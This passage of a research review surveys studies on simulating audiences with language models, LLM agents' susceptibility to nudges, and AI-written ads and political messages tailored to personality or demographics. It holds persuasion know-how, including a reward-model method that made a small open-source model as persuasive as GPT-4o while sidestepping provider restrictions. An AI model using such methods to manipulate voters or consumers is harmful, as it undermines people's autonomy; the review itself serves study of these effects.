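Some evidence also supports simulation. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Nature* by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and others, whose title states that language models can predict the results of social science experiments. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) lists further recent work for and against simulation. Kirk and colleagues found that the responses of participants and their simulated twins changed at similar rates. But Zhou and colleagues found simulated users too cooperative, and Chen found that simulated customers understate the differences between real groups. Chen's result is especially relevant to tailoring, which depends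 on those differences. Accuracy seems to vary so much with the task that good results in one area are little evidence that simulation would work for farmers or car owners.

### Models that are easily nudged

Part of the exaggeration may come from how language models respond to nudges in general. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had eight models play a game designed for people. The player picks one of several baskets of prizes, whose contents are hidden in a grid, and spends points to reveal each cell. In half the games, one basket was offered as the default.

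| Player | Chose the default basket when nudged |
|---|---|
| People | 88% |
| GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3 Haiku | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89–91% |

The researchers also class GPT-4o mini as hypersensitive. People chose the same basket 51% of the time without the nudge, so the default had a large effect on them too, and the two models in the last row did not differ significantly from people. People and models differed more clearly in their response to a suggestion made at the start of the game, which people took 37% of the time and the models took between 62% and 99% of the time. But when the suggestion came after the player had chosen, two models took it less often than people did. Showing the models examples of human play made their choices more human in some respects, but they remained hypersensitive.

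A second set of experiments used an online shop. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 models choose between pairs of products, sometimes with a line such as "This product is a best seller!" under one of them. Thirty people faced the same choices. On average, a nudge made people 9.9 percentage points more likely to choose a product. For the models, the effect ranged from −4 to +37 points, and 8 of the 17 responded more strongly than people did. The researchers also report a 62-point effect for GPT-4o, but it comes from a version in which the two products had the same price and rating, which the human participants did not try.

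The shopping agents responded even more strongly to descriptions of the user. When told that the user "highly values recommendations from experts", they chose the expert-recommended product almost every time and largely ignored price and rating, but they nearly stopped responding to the recommendation if the profile said the user distrusts experts. Cherep and colleagues compare these profiles to switches. A persona that names one motive, such as a farmer who follows the neighbours, may have the same effect, whereas real farmers who care about their neighbours' opinion also care about the weather and their debts.

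The problem persists in newer models. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had 3,600 agents use a web browser to buy from a simulated grocery shop. The agents ran on six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and chose between two products in each of six categories. Without a nudge, they picked the target product about 50% of the time. When the shop had already selected it, they kept it 92% of the time with reasoning switched off and 86% with reasoning set to high. When the shop instead used a social cue, saying the product had the highest customer satisfaction, they chose it 96% of the time without reasoning and 98% with it.

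The experiment had no human participants, and customer satisfaction is a reasonable basis for choosing a product when the chooser has no preferences. Still, rates this high are a problem for anyone using such a model as a test audience, because if nearly every social message succeeds, a search can't be used to identify the better ones.

The agents in these three studies were playing a game or shopping for a user, with no instructions to imitate a person, so their sensitivity may not carry over fully to a model acting as a farmer or a voter. But the MIT copies were told to imitate people, and they were also far too easy to persuade.

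### How a search exploits the simulator

Every simulated score is the sum of the effect a message would have on people and the simulator's error for that message. A search uses only this total, so it favours messages with large errors that raise their scores as well as messages with large effects. If the errors vary more than the effects, the messages it selects will score well mostly because of error.

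The size of the problem depends on the correlation, r, between messages' effects on the simulated audience and their effects on people. If the simulation's errors are independent of the real effects and both follow a bell curve, the share of a message's simulated lead that carries over to people is r². Namikoshi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.22, so the share is about 0.05. A message that scored 10 points above average with their simulated audience would be expected to score about half a point above average with people.

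Longer searches improve the real effect, but they raise the simulator score much more, so the gap between the two widens. The best of 25 random messages will score about 2 standard deviations above average on the simulator, and the best of 250 about 2.8. With a correlation of 0.22, the expected advantage with people rises from 0.43 to 0.62 standard deviations.

An evolutionary search can do worse than this because it builds new messages from the ones that scored highest. Suppose a simulated farmer complies with almost any message that names a neighbour who has already joined. In the first generation, a few messages happen to name one, so they score well and become parents. Crossover copies the named neighbour into other messages, and reflection, which shows the model the top-scoring messages, encourages it to add more names. After several generations, every message names many neighbours and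 scores are higher than ever. A real farmer who knows that these neighbours have planted nothing would throw the letter away, but the search cannot detect this because it scores only the simulated farmer's decisions.

Testing the winning message on new personas would not reveal a weakness that every persona shares because the same model plays them all.

There is some evidence that simulated audiences have crude weaknesses, such as being swayed by repetition. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tested six persuaders on simulated targets. Five were language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The sixth was a program that only repeated that the claim under discussion was true, or that it was false. When an ordinary language model played the target, the program was the second most persuasive of the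 six. When the target's instructions also described a set of related beliefs, the program ranked first. In one example about internet censorship, repetition moved the target's belief from 0.03 to 0.92 on a scale of 0 to 1, while GPT-5's arguments left it at 0.03.

A search using either target would have ended up producing messages that give no reasons. Moore and colleagues did not test the repeated assertion on people, so its true rank is unknown, but it probably would not beat the arguments of the best available models.

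### Better simulations and real feedback

One remedy is to make the simulated audience more varied. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to improve a program that writes personas. Each version of the program wrote 25 personas for a given situation, and a language model answered a questionnaire as each of them. AlphaEvolve kept the versions whose personas gave the widest spread of answers.

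The researchers then compared the answers of 100 of the resulting personas with those of 1,000 real people on a Big Five questionnaire that the search had never used. The personas covered 62.9% of the range of human answers, and 98% of them fell within that range. A set based on American demographic statistics covered 51.5%, and a program that Claude Opus 4.6 had written to produce diverse personas covered 54.1%. The evolved personas also behaved less alike than those from the comparison methods. For example, after a simulated car crash, the comparison personas tended to be polite to the distracted driver who had hit them, while some of the evolved ones lost their temper.

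This would help with an audience like Namikoshi and colleagues', which contained nobody strongly opposed to electric cars. But Paglieri and colleagues tested the personas' questionnaire answers and reactions to situations, not whether they changed their minds, so the results do not show that the personas respond to persuasion as people do. A hostile persona may still be persuaded by the first message that mentions a neighbour. Wide coverage also gives rare types more weight than they have in the population, and a planner would have to correct for this before estimating an average effect.

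In Moore and colleagues' framework, PersuasionTrace, people report how much they agree with a claim after every message in a conversation, instead of only before and after the conversation. About half of the people barely changed how much they agreed. The rest changed a lot early on, then drifted part of the way back.

The researchers built a simulated target to reproduce this. It holds a small network of linked beliefs, each with a probability. For the claim that social media makes people stupid, a linked belief might be that short videos reduce attention span. A language model splits each incoming message into separate arguments, and fixed rules raise or lower the beliefs that each argument bears on. A language model writes the target's reply only after this update. Because the reply doesn't determine the belief, a model's tendency to agree has less influence on the result.

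GPT-5.4 rated conversations from 0 to 100 for how human the target seemed. The new target averaged 81, real people 80 and the ordinary simulator 65. The repeated assertion, which had done well on the other targets, came last of the six persuaders with the new target. A language model's ratings of humanness are weak evidence, and a test against people's final beliefs was much less decisive. On the single claim tested, the average error was 0.143 for the new target and 0.145 for the ordinary simulator, a difference Moore and colleagues treat as a pilot result. The method also needs a separate network for every claim and does not model distrust of the persuader, which would matter a good deal for farmers who dislike being steered.

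An easier precaution is to check whether a result holds when details that shouldn't matter are changed. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had pairs of models play a repeated game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. They described the same self-interested persona in either a plain paragraph or a bulleted list. This change of format moved the rate of cooperation by 76 percentage points with GPT-5.2, about 77 with Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 with DeepSeek-V3.2.

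Ye and colleagues propose a checklist of such variations, called TRAILS, and ask for the strictest audits when a simulation supports a claim about a policy or an intervention. For an evolved nudge, that would mean rescoring the finalists with reworded personas and with other companies' models, and dropping any message that wins in only one set-up. A result that passes this audit could still be wrong, because models trained on similar data may share the same mistake.

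Only people's responses can show whether simulated audiences respond as people do, and Doudkin and colleagues recommend using those responses to recalibrate simulations repeatedly. But a researcher needs about 6,500 people per message to distinguish reliably between a message that 20% of recipients act on and one that 22% act on. Testing 250 evolved messages that way would take about 1.6 million people, more than most planners could ever contact. Testing the best two alongside a good generic message would take fewer than 20,000. Even a simulator with a correlation of 0.22 is of some use in choosing those two, provided the trial with people decides which message to send.

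## Advertisements and appeals written for personality profiles

Companies that advertise online already test messages on large numbers of people. A platform such as Facebook can show two versions of an advertisement to millions of users within days and count who clicks and who buys. The best-known evidence for matching messages to personality comes from such tests, which researchers ran before language models could write the advertisements.

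### Three campaigns on Facebook

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, ran three campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook let advertisers choose an audience by what people had liked, but not by personality. The researchers therefore used a database linking millions of users' likes to their scores on a 100-item personality questionnaire to pick likes that were typical of people at either end of a trait. For example, liking "Stargate" or "Computers" suggested introversion, and liking "Making People Laugh" suggested extraversion. They targeted each person on the basis of only one such like and did not measure the personality of anyone in the audience.

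The first campaign advertised a British beauty retailer to women. The researchers wrote some advertisements for introverts and some for extraverts, and showed both kinds to both groups. Women were 1.54 times as likely to buy something after an advertisement matched to their personality as after a mismatched one, though no more likely to click. Of the 3.1 million women reached, 390 bought something, or about 15 per 100,000 after matched advertisements and 10 per 100,000 after mismatched ones.

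The second campaign promoted a crossword app to people high or low in openness. It reached 84,176 people and led to 500 installs. People who saw the matched advertisement were 1.38 times as likely to click and 1.31 times as likely to install the app.

These ratios compare advertisements that match the recipient's personality with ones that don't. The published counts can also be used to compare matching with sending everyone the advertisement that sells best overall.

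| Audience | Matched advertisement | Opposite advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts (purchases per 100,000) | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts (purchases per 100,000) | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Low openness (installs per 1,000) | 9.6 | 4.1 |
| High openness (installs per 1,000) | 4.8 | 5.4 |

In the beauty campaign, the advertisements for introverts sold fairly well to both audiences. If the audiences were the same size, sending those advertisements to everyone would produce about 13.6 purchases per 100,000, compared with 15.1 for matching. This reduces the advantage of matching from 54% to 11%. The remaining advantage comes entirely from the extraverts, whose preference for their own advertisements could be due to chance (p ≈ .10). In the crossword campaign, the advertisement for people low in openness did best with both audiences, so matching had no advantage over sending it to everyone.

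The third campaign did compare a tailored advertisement with an ordinary one. A games company was already advertising a puzzle game to people who liked similar games, and who turned out to be rather introverted. The company's standard text advertised "intense action", while the researchers' version read "Phew! Hard day? How about a puzzle to wind down with?" The new text raised installs from 0.32% to 0.37% of the people reached. The campaign had no extraverted audience for comparison, so the calmer text may simply have been a better advertisement for people of any personality, although Matz and colleagues report further analyses suggesting this is not the whole explanation.

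### Who saw which advertisement

Dean Eckles and others objected that Facebook does not show advertisements to people at random. Its software predicts who will respond to each advertisement and aims it at those people, even within an audience the advertiser has chosen. Suppose the software finds that the extraverts' advertisement sells best to women who have just been shopping for make-up, and that it can find more of these women in the extraverted audience. Purchases from advertisements matched to personality would then go up even if personality affected nobody's decision.

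In *Reply to Eckles et al*, the original researchers agree that such software can threaten field studies but argue that it is unlikely to explain their results. The beauty retailer's results partly support them, because the matched advertisement did better in both audiences. To produce that pattern, the software would have to favour different advertisements in different audiences, which is possible because it learns separately about each combination of advertisement and audience. The crossword campaign also does not look evenly split, since among people low in openness, 18,210 saw the matched advertisement and only 8,926 saw the other.

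Later work has strengthened the general objection. The American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) describes a study showing that the platforms' own A/B tests, which compare two versions of an advertisement, do not support causal conclusions, unlike randomised experiments. It recommends continuing to use the tests to predict which advertisement will do best on the same platform with the same settings.

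El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, showed that wording affects who sees an advertisement. They promoted a travel article on Meta's platforms to a UK audience, with no other targeting. An image with no text went to an audience that was 62.7% men. Adding text in a style meant for women cut the men's share to 54.4%. But text in a style meant for people over 55 reduced their share of the audience from 14% to 8%.

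The safest conclusion from the 2017 campaigns is that advertisements matched to personality sold more than mismatched ones when Facebook chose who saw them. It is unknown how much of the difference came from people responding to the wording.

### Messages written by ChatGPT

The 2017 researchers had to write their own advertisements. In 2024, Matz and a different group of colleagues published four studies in which OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 did the writing. The studies analysed answers from 1,788 participants, though the 297 in the last study had all taken part before.

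The prompts were very short. One asked for an iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic", and another for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants saw the two advertisements side by side, rated which was more effective on an 11-point scale, and then filled in a Big Five questionnaire. The next table shows how many standard deviations preference for the matching advertisement rose with each standard deviation increase in the trait.

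| Trait | iPhone (120 people) | iPhone (471 people) | Nike trainers (192 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Extraversion | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Agreeableness | −0.17 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) | 0.00 (not significant) |

Agreeableness never showed an effect. The researchers suggest that this may be because agreeable people respond well to persuasion of any kind, or because none of the messages mentioned kindness or harmony, which such people value. The researchers left out neuroticism because they expected an advertisement written for calm people to appeal to anxious people as well.

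In tests of other profiles, messages encouraging exercise were written either for people who pursue gains or for people who try to avoid losses, but they were not significantly more effective on the people they were written for. Appeals for climate action that stressed loyalty, fairness or authority worked better on people who shared that moral value, but appeals that stressed care or purity did not.

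In the larger iPhone test, the researchers told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements, and told others that it had written them for particular personalities. Neither statement significantly changed the matching effect. This suggests that labels may not protect people, although participants rating advertisements for a study may be less wary than people about to spend money.

Showing two advertisements together makes their differences obvious, but people rarely see advertisements that way. So in a later, preregistered test, each of 320 people saw only one iPhone advertisement, written for either introverts or extraverts. Matching the advertisement to their personality still improved their ratings by 0.25 standard deviations, but it had almost no effect on how much they said they would pay (0.04, p = .74). In an earlier test, each person had seen several advertisements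 in turn. When the advertisement suited extraverts, people would pay $33 more for the phone for each additional standard deviation of extraversion.

The last study compared tailored messages with generic ones, which is the comparison that matters most to a sender. The researchers used personality scores from six to nine months earlier to pick the trait on which each participant was furthest from average. They then had ChatGPT write advertisements suited to that trait for a weekend in Rome and for Nike trainers. The tailored Rome advertisement scored 0.43 points higher than a generic one on a 7-point scale, and people said they would pay $117 more for the trip. For the trainers, the differences were 0.17 points and $5, and neither was significant.

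The Rome result is the best evidence in these studies that tailoring adds something, but it has two weaknesses. First, the generic advertisement was picked at random from five, whereas a real advertiser would test all five and use the best. Second, nobody saw an advertisement written for somebody else's personality. Asking ChatGPT to write for a particular kind of reader may have led it to produce a livelier or more specific advertisement that everyone would have preferred.

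Across all four studies, 30 of the 33 effects were in the predicted direction and 20 were statistically significant. The pattern is consistent, but the studies measured only ratings and stated intentions, not whether people bought a phone or went to Rome. The effects were generally weaker on how much people said they would pay than on ratings.

### Style, content and what suits the product

Some later studies help explain why a matching effect appears for one product but not another. For *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*, Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) had GPT-4 write pairs of messages in Chinese, one for people high in a trait and one for people low in it. They analysed answers from 618 people across three studies.

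The first study tested messages about smartwatches and flu vaccination, tailored to openness and conscientiousness. Of the four combinations, only conscientiousness and vaccination showed a matching effect. When the researchers read the messages, they found that GPT-4 had changed the argument as well as the style. The message for practical people described a watch that handles calls, payments and health data. The message for open and artistic people focused on creativity and self-expression, with little about what the watch does.

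In the second study, the prompts for GPT-4 specified which functions or benefits every version had to mention. Matching effects then appeared in three of the four combinations, with differences of about 0.3 to 0.45 standard deviations between people high and low in the trait. A third study extended this to five more topics, and 16 of 18 comparisons were significant. At least one of the significant comparisons involved agreeableness, in appeals for disaster relief. This fits the suggestion that the earlier messages failed with agreeable people because the messages never mentioned kindness.

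But some styles suited the topic so well that most people preferred them. On average, participants favoured the extraverted advertisement for a music festival by 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations, and the largest gap between high and low scorers on any topic was 0.68. Even the introverts must therefore have preferred the extraverted version on average, so a festival organiser would gain nothing from identifying them. The study did not test a generic message. Its participants were mostly graduates in their twenties, and they only gave ratings.

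Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, also found that matching advertisements to personality worked for one trait, openness, but not for another, neuroticism. They had GPT-3.5 write one-line advertisements for an imaginary phone, some for people high in openness and some for people high in neuroticism, and compared them with human-written ones. Each of 400 people rated one advertisement on 5-point scales. Among those who saw the AI's openness advertisement, people high in openness rated the product 4.14, compared with 3.71 from everyone else, and there was a similar gap in willingness to buy it. People high in neuroticism gave the advertisement written for them slightly lower scores than other people did, but the difference was not significant.

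The openness result may have a simpler explanation. It compares different people's ratings of the same advertisement, and people who enjoy novelty may like any advertisement for a new phone. When participants saw all four texts together, 58% of their choices were for the two openness advertisements.

In a second experiment, with 800 people, the researchers dropped personality and used GPT-5 and two other recent models to write the text for complete advertisements based on general principles of persuasion, with AI-generated images. People preferred the AI's advertisement to a human-made one 59% of the time. The AI did best with appeals to authority (63%) and consensus (62.5%), and had no clear advantage with scarcity (51.5%). The experiment tested each principle with only one pair of advertisements, so the exact figures may not generalise. Still, the results suggest that newer models can improve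 advertising considerably without knowing anything about the recipient, which would also make it harder for tailored advertisements to outperform generic ones.

### Tests with clicks, donations and repeated messages

El Fraihi and colleagues also measured what people did when they saw AI-written advertisements on Meta's platforms. They tailored the texts to age or sex because Meta reports results by those characteristics but not by personality. For each of four groups (women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people over 55), they ran an image with no text, a generic text and three tailored texts. One tailored text adapted the style, another added themes the group was assumed to like, and the third stressed the parts of the article most likely to interest it.

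None of the three kinds of tailoring significantly raised engagement (likes, comments, shares and saves). Among women, 27% engaged with the text in an adapted style and 21% with the generic text, a difference that was not quite significant. Among people over 55, significantly fewer engaged with the adapted style (14%) than with the generic text (19%). In a separate survey, men, women and young adults all chose the generic text as the most appealing.

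This test could easily have missed a small benefit. Each version reached about 500 to 800 people, enough to detect a difference of 6 or 7 percentage points but not one of 2. All the advertisements promoted a single travel article, and Meta's software again chose who saw which version. The result is evidence against large effects of tailoring by age and sex, but it provides little evidence about tailoring by personality.

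Donations are a better measure of behaviour because giving costs people money. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, gave participants a 10-cent bonus that they could keep or divide among six cancer charities. Either a person or GPT-4.5 wrote each charity's appeal as a short social media post. Some appeals were generic, and some were tailored to the participant's age, sex, politics and religiosity. The rest were tailored to the opposite kind of person, so an older, religious, right-leaning man might see an appeal written for a young, secular, left-leaning woman.

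In the first experiment, with 658 people, correctly tailored appeals raised no more money than generic ones, and wrongly tailored appeals reduced donations. In the second, with 642 people, correct tailoring increased donations and wrong tailoring made almost no difference. Correctly tailored appeals received 13.7% of the bonus on average, generic ones 11.1% and wrongly tailored ones 11.0%.

Part of the change may come from the human writers. In the second experiment, they were ordinary Americans writing for people like themselves, with a prize for the most successful appeals. But the AI's appeals were the same in both experiments, so the human writers can't explain any change in how well those worked. GPT-4.5's appeals raised more than the human writers' both times, by 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points of the bonus per appeal. With a 10-cent bonus, both differences are less than a third of a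 cent.

The effects of tailoring might also build up over many messages. Hofer, Haag and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure*, using messages that encouraged physical activity. This study is separate from the one that compared language models with a bandit. Ninety people described five moments from the past week, and GPT-4o wrote messages for those moments. Half of the versions of the system were given the person's Big Five scores. Participants rated 2,345 messages on qualities such as relevance, professionalism and how annoyed the message made them.

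Giving the model someone's personality profile made no detectable difference to how that person rated an individual message. However, people who received a larger share of personality-informed messages gave better overall ratings on 14 of 17 measures. The researchers suggest that a consistent style may build rapport gradually. The evidence for this is thin, because everyone's share fell between 40% and 57%, and the shares were not assigned at random but depended on when the model decided a message was worth sending. It is also hard to see how a few more of these messages could improve someone's opinion of the whole set if the messages were no better individually. Differences in how generously the 90 participants rate things seem a likelier explanation.

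A system can also match its own personality to the user's. In Eder, Lechner and Jakesch's *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 1,000 people spent three to five minutes discussing a topic such as space exploration with GPT-5, which acted as either an introvert or an extravert. Matching personalities had little or no effect, and introverts found the introverted assistant less trustworthy and competent. Whether the assistant shared the participant's opinion mattered much more. If that holds elsewhere, a sender would learn more from asking people their opinion on the subject than from giving them a personality test, which is especially relevant to political messages.

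### How often the profile must be right

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they compare. Suppose a generic message persuades 20% of people, one matched to the reader's personality persuades 22%, and a mismatched one persuades 17%. Matching then gains 5 percentage points over the mismatched message but only 2 over the generic one.

Real profiling makes mistakes. If it is right with probability p, tailoring gains 2 points that often and loses 3 points the rest of the time, so the average gain is 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3. This is positive only when p is above 60%. At 70%, the sender gains half a point on average, and at 50% the sender loses half a point and would do better with the generic message. In general, if a match gains G and a mismatch loses L, profiling pays when

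p > L / (G + L)

Whether a program can classify 60% of people correctly depends on how accurately it measures personality. Suppose it divides people into introverts and extraverts at the midpoint of an estimated score that has a correlation of r with the true score. If both scores follow a bell curve, the program classifies a share of 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π correctly. It needs a correlation of about 0.31 to reach 60%. A correlation of 0.4 gives 63%, and the average gain is then only about 0.15 points out of a possible 2.

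A proper questionnaire is much more accurate but still makes errors. In the ChatGPT studies, people's scores after six to nine months had an average correlation of 0.88 with their earlier ones. By the same formula, about 16% of people would have crossed the midpoint. Most of them would score close to it, where the wrong message probably does less harm, so the calculation somewhat overstates the harm.

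The formula makes the loss from a mismatch look much more certain than it is. In Caffier and colleagues' second experiment, a correct match gained 2.6 points of the bonus and a mismatch lost 0.1, so profiling would be worthwhile even if it were right only 4% of the time. But the same participants could also press "like" or "dislike", and their average response to the AI's appeals, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.68 with correct tailoring, 0.65 with generic text and 0.46 with wrong tailoring. By that measure, profiling has to be right about 86% of the time. These thresholds are rough, because some of the differences used to calculate them could be due to chance. The mismatched appeals also had every characteristic wrong at once, whereas a real profile might have someone's age right and their religion wrong.

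Caffier and colleagues advise fundraisers to use generic appeals when their data may be unreliable. A sender can also tailor the message only for people whose profiles the program can predict with high enough confidence, and send everyone else the generic one. This avoids most of the losses, but it limits the benefit of tailoring to people with the clearest profiles.

### Advertisements chosen from chatbot conversations

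People tell chatbots far more about themselves than a single like reveals, and companies have begun to use this for advertising. In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see. Its example was someone who chats about hiking and later sees advertisements for hiking boots. Meta said it would not base advertisements on conversations about subjects such as religion, health, politics or sexual orientation.

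OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for some American users, placing them below an answer when a product was relevant to the conversation. It said that advertisers would not see the conversations or influence the answers, and that users could turn personalisation off.

Both announcements describe choosing advertisements based on a person's interests, which doesn't require knowing their personality. Someone who has just asked about hiking boots is a likely customer whether or not they are an extravert. But the same conversations could also reveal their personality, or the opinions that mattered more than personality in Eder and colleagues' experiment, and a language model could then tailor the advertisement to either.

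Meguellati and colleagues cite a study by Tang and others in which people often overlooked personalised advertisements inside a chatbot's answers. When the chatbot disclosed the advertisements, people trusted it less and found them more intrusive.

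## Political messages tailored to the voter

Political microtargeting means tailoring messages to individuals or small groups of voters. The chief executive of Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, claimed that the firm could win voters over by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) think the firm probably exaggerated. Language models have since made microtargeting far cheaper, but researchers disagree about whether it changes more minds than sending everyone the same good message.

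### Debating GPT-4

The most striking result in favour of tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 900 Americans for online debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each person debated another participant or GPT-4 for ten minutes, arguing for a randomly assigned side. Some opponents were given the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

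People who debated GPT-4 with the six facts had 81.2% higher odds of ending up closer to their opponent's side than people who debated a human without the facts. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 30% of people ended up closer to the side of a human opponent without the facts, the odds would be 30/70, or 0.43. Odds 81.2% higher would be 0.78, which is a probability of 44%, an increase of 14 percentage points.

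That comparison changes both the debater and what the debater knows. GPT-4 without the facts had odds 21.9% higher than an uninformed human, or 34% in the same example, but the difference was not significant. Humans who had the facts did no better than humans who didn't. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the facts isolates the effect of tailoring. The original article reported that this difference was significant (p = .04), but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected a calculation error in *Author Correction*. The corrected estimate is 48.7% higher odds, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher (p = .07), so tailoring may have helped a great deal or not at all.

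The debate format also makes the result hard to apply to campaigns, because someone who reads a campaign message has not just spent ten minutes defending the opposite view. In every condition except GPT-4 with the facts, participants tended to move towards the side they had just argued for.

### Advertisements matched to openness

Simchon and colleagues tailored political advertisements to personality instead of demographics. They had GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrite British Facebook ads, once for people high in openness and once for people low in it. They kept the ten pairs from each model whose versions differed most. About 800 people per model saw one version from each pair and rated its persuasiveness from 1 to 5.

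Ratings of ChatGPT's advertisements fell by 0.03 for each standard deviation of mismatch between the advertisement and the reader. The effect for GPT-3 was smaller and not quite statistically significant. The researchers had earlier tested real advertisements without rewriting them and found a larger effect of 0.07 to 0.08.

These numbers are small, but Simchon and colleagues argue that they matter at scale. In their simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade 2,490 more people in every 100,000, and many elections are closer than that. However, "persuade" here means moving someone's rating of the advertisement past the middle of the scale, and a person can find an advertisement fairly persuasive and still vote as before. Like many tests of personality-matched consumer advertisements, the comparison also lacks a group that saw a generic version written by the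 same model.

The same research group later found that matched advertisements kept their advantage even when a pop-up told readers about the targeting (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, 2025).

### Tailored messages against generic ones

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared tailored messages with a generic one. For some participants, a program inserted up to nine facts about their demographics and politics into GPT-4's instructions, and GPT-4 wrote each of them a 200-word message on the spot. Others read a generic message or one tailored to incorrect facts about them. The table shows how many points each kind of message moved opinion on a 100-point scale, compared with no message.

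| Issue | Tailored | Generic | Wrongly tailored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

The generic message did significantly better than the tailored one on China and NATO, but its average advantage was not significant (p = .23). Tailoring to nine facts worked no better than tailoring to one. If the average advantage is real, a campaign would do worse by tailoring its messages, even with perfectly accurate profiles.

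Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4's messages may reflect a stereotype of what, say, Democrats believe, which would put off the many Democrats who don't fit it. Or the strongest case for a policy may be much the same for everyone. When Teeny and Matz warned against treating the result as conclusive, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They had tested one model with one style of instruction, and they expected that other experiments might find an advantage from tailoring.

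In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 try to change the views of about 1,860 Americans on immigration and 1,820 on the place of teachers' personal politics in the classroom. Participants received a generic message, a tailored message or one of two kinds of six-turn conversation. All four moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. None of the other three was clearly better than the generic message, although the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 2 points.

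Argyle and colleagues also had a model summarise each message's main argument in one sentence. The tailored and generic messages differed in wording but made largely the same arguments. The experiments were therefore a clean test of presentation, but they provide little evidence about tailoring that picks a different argument for each person, which is how Salvi and colleagues suspect GPT-4 used the facts in their debates.

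A campaign can also tailor the apparent speaker. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, had GPT-4 write in the language of the reader's party without naming the party. Among 4,955 Americans, these messages did about 1.2 points better than ordinary GPT-4 messages when they argued for a position and about 1.3 points worse when they argued against one, but neither difference was significant. Readers correctly identified the intended party only 46% of the time, so the imitation may just have been poor. The ordinary GPT-4 messages did 2.4 to 3 points better than those written by professional political consultants.

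### What adds more than tailoring

The largest experiments on the subject put tailoring alongside other ways of making a model more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 people in the UK. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers tested three ways of personalising them:

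- They put the person's starting opinion, and the person's own explanation of it, into the model's instructions.
- They trained models on persuasive earlier conversations together with the participants' opinions, explanations and nine demographic and political facts.
- They used the same information to train a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change someone's mind. The system wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest prediction.

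Together, these methods added 0.43 percentage points to the change in opinion (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single method added more than 1 point. The study had enough participants for the researchers to be confident that the effect was above zero, but it was small compared with the 9.4-point average effect of a conversation, and several other changes added more.

| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
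|---|---|
| Personalising, all methods together | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Reward model without personal data, open-source models | 2.32 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were similar in size but differed in their post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. The reward model added only about 0.6 points to the effect of the companies' own models. But it raised the effect of a small open-source model from about 6 points to 9, making that model at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A group with little money could therefore build its own persuasive system and avoid any restrictions the large companies impose.

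A reward model does much the same job as the fitness score in ECHO-MIMIC, but the researchers trained this one on 56,283 conversations in which real people had reported their opinions. It was therefore more likely to reward what works on people.

The 0.43-point figure measures what personal data adds to a conversation that already adapts to the person, because the model can respond to whatever they have just written, with or without a profile. The experiments did not test Big Five profiles, but they did test moral reframing, in which the model presents a policy in terms of values the audience holds. Instructing the model to do this worked less well than simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could.

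### Persuasion and accuracy

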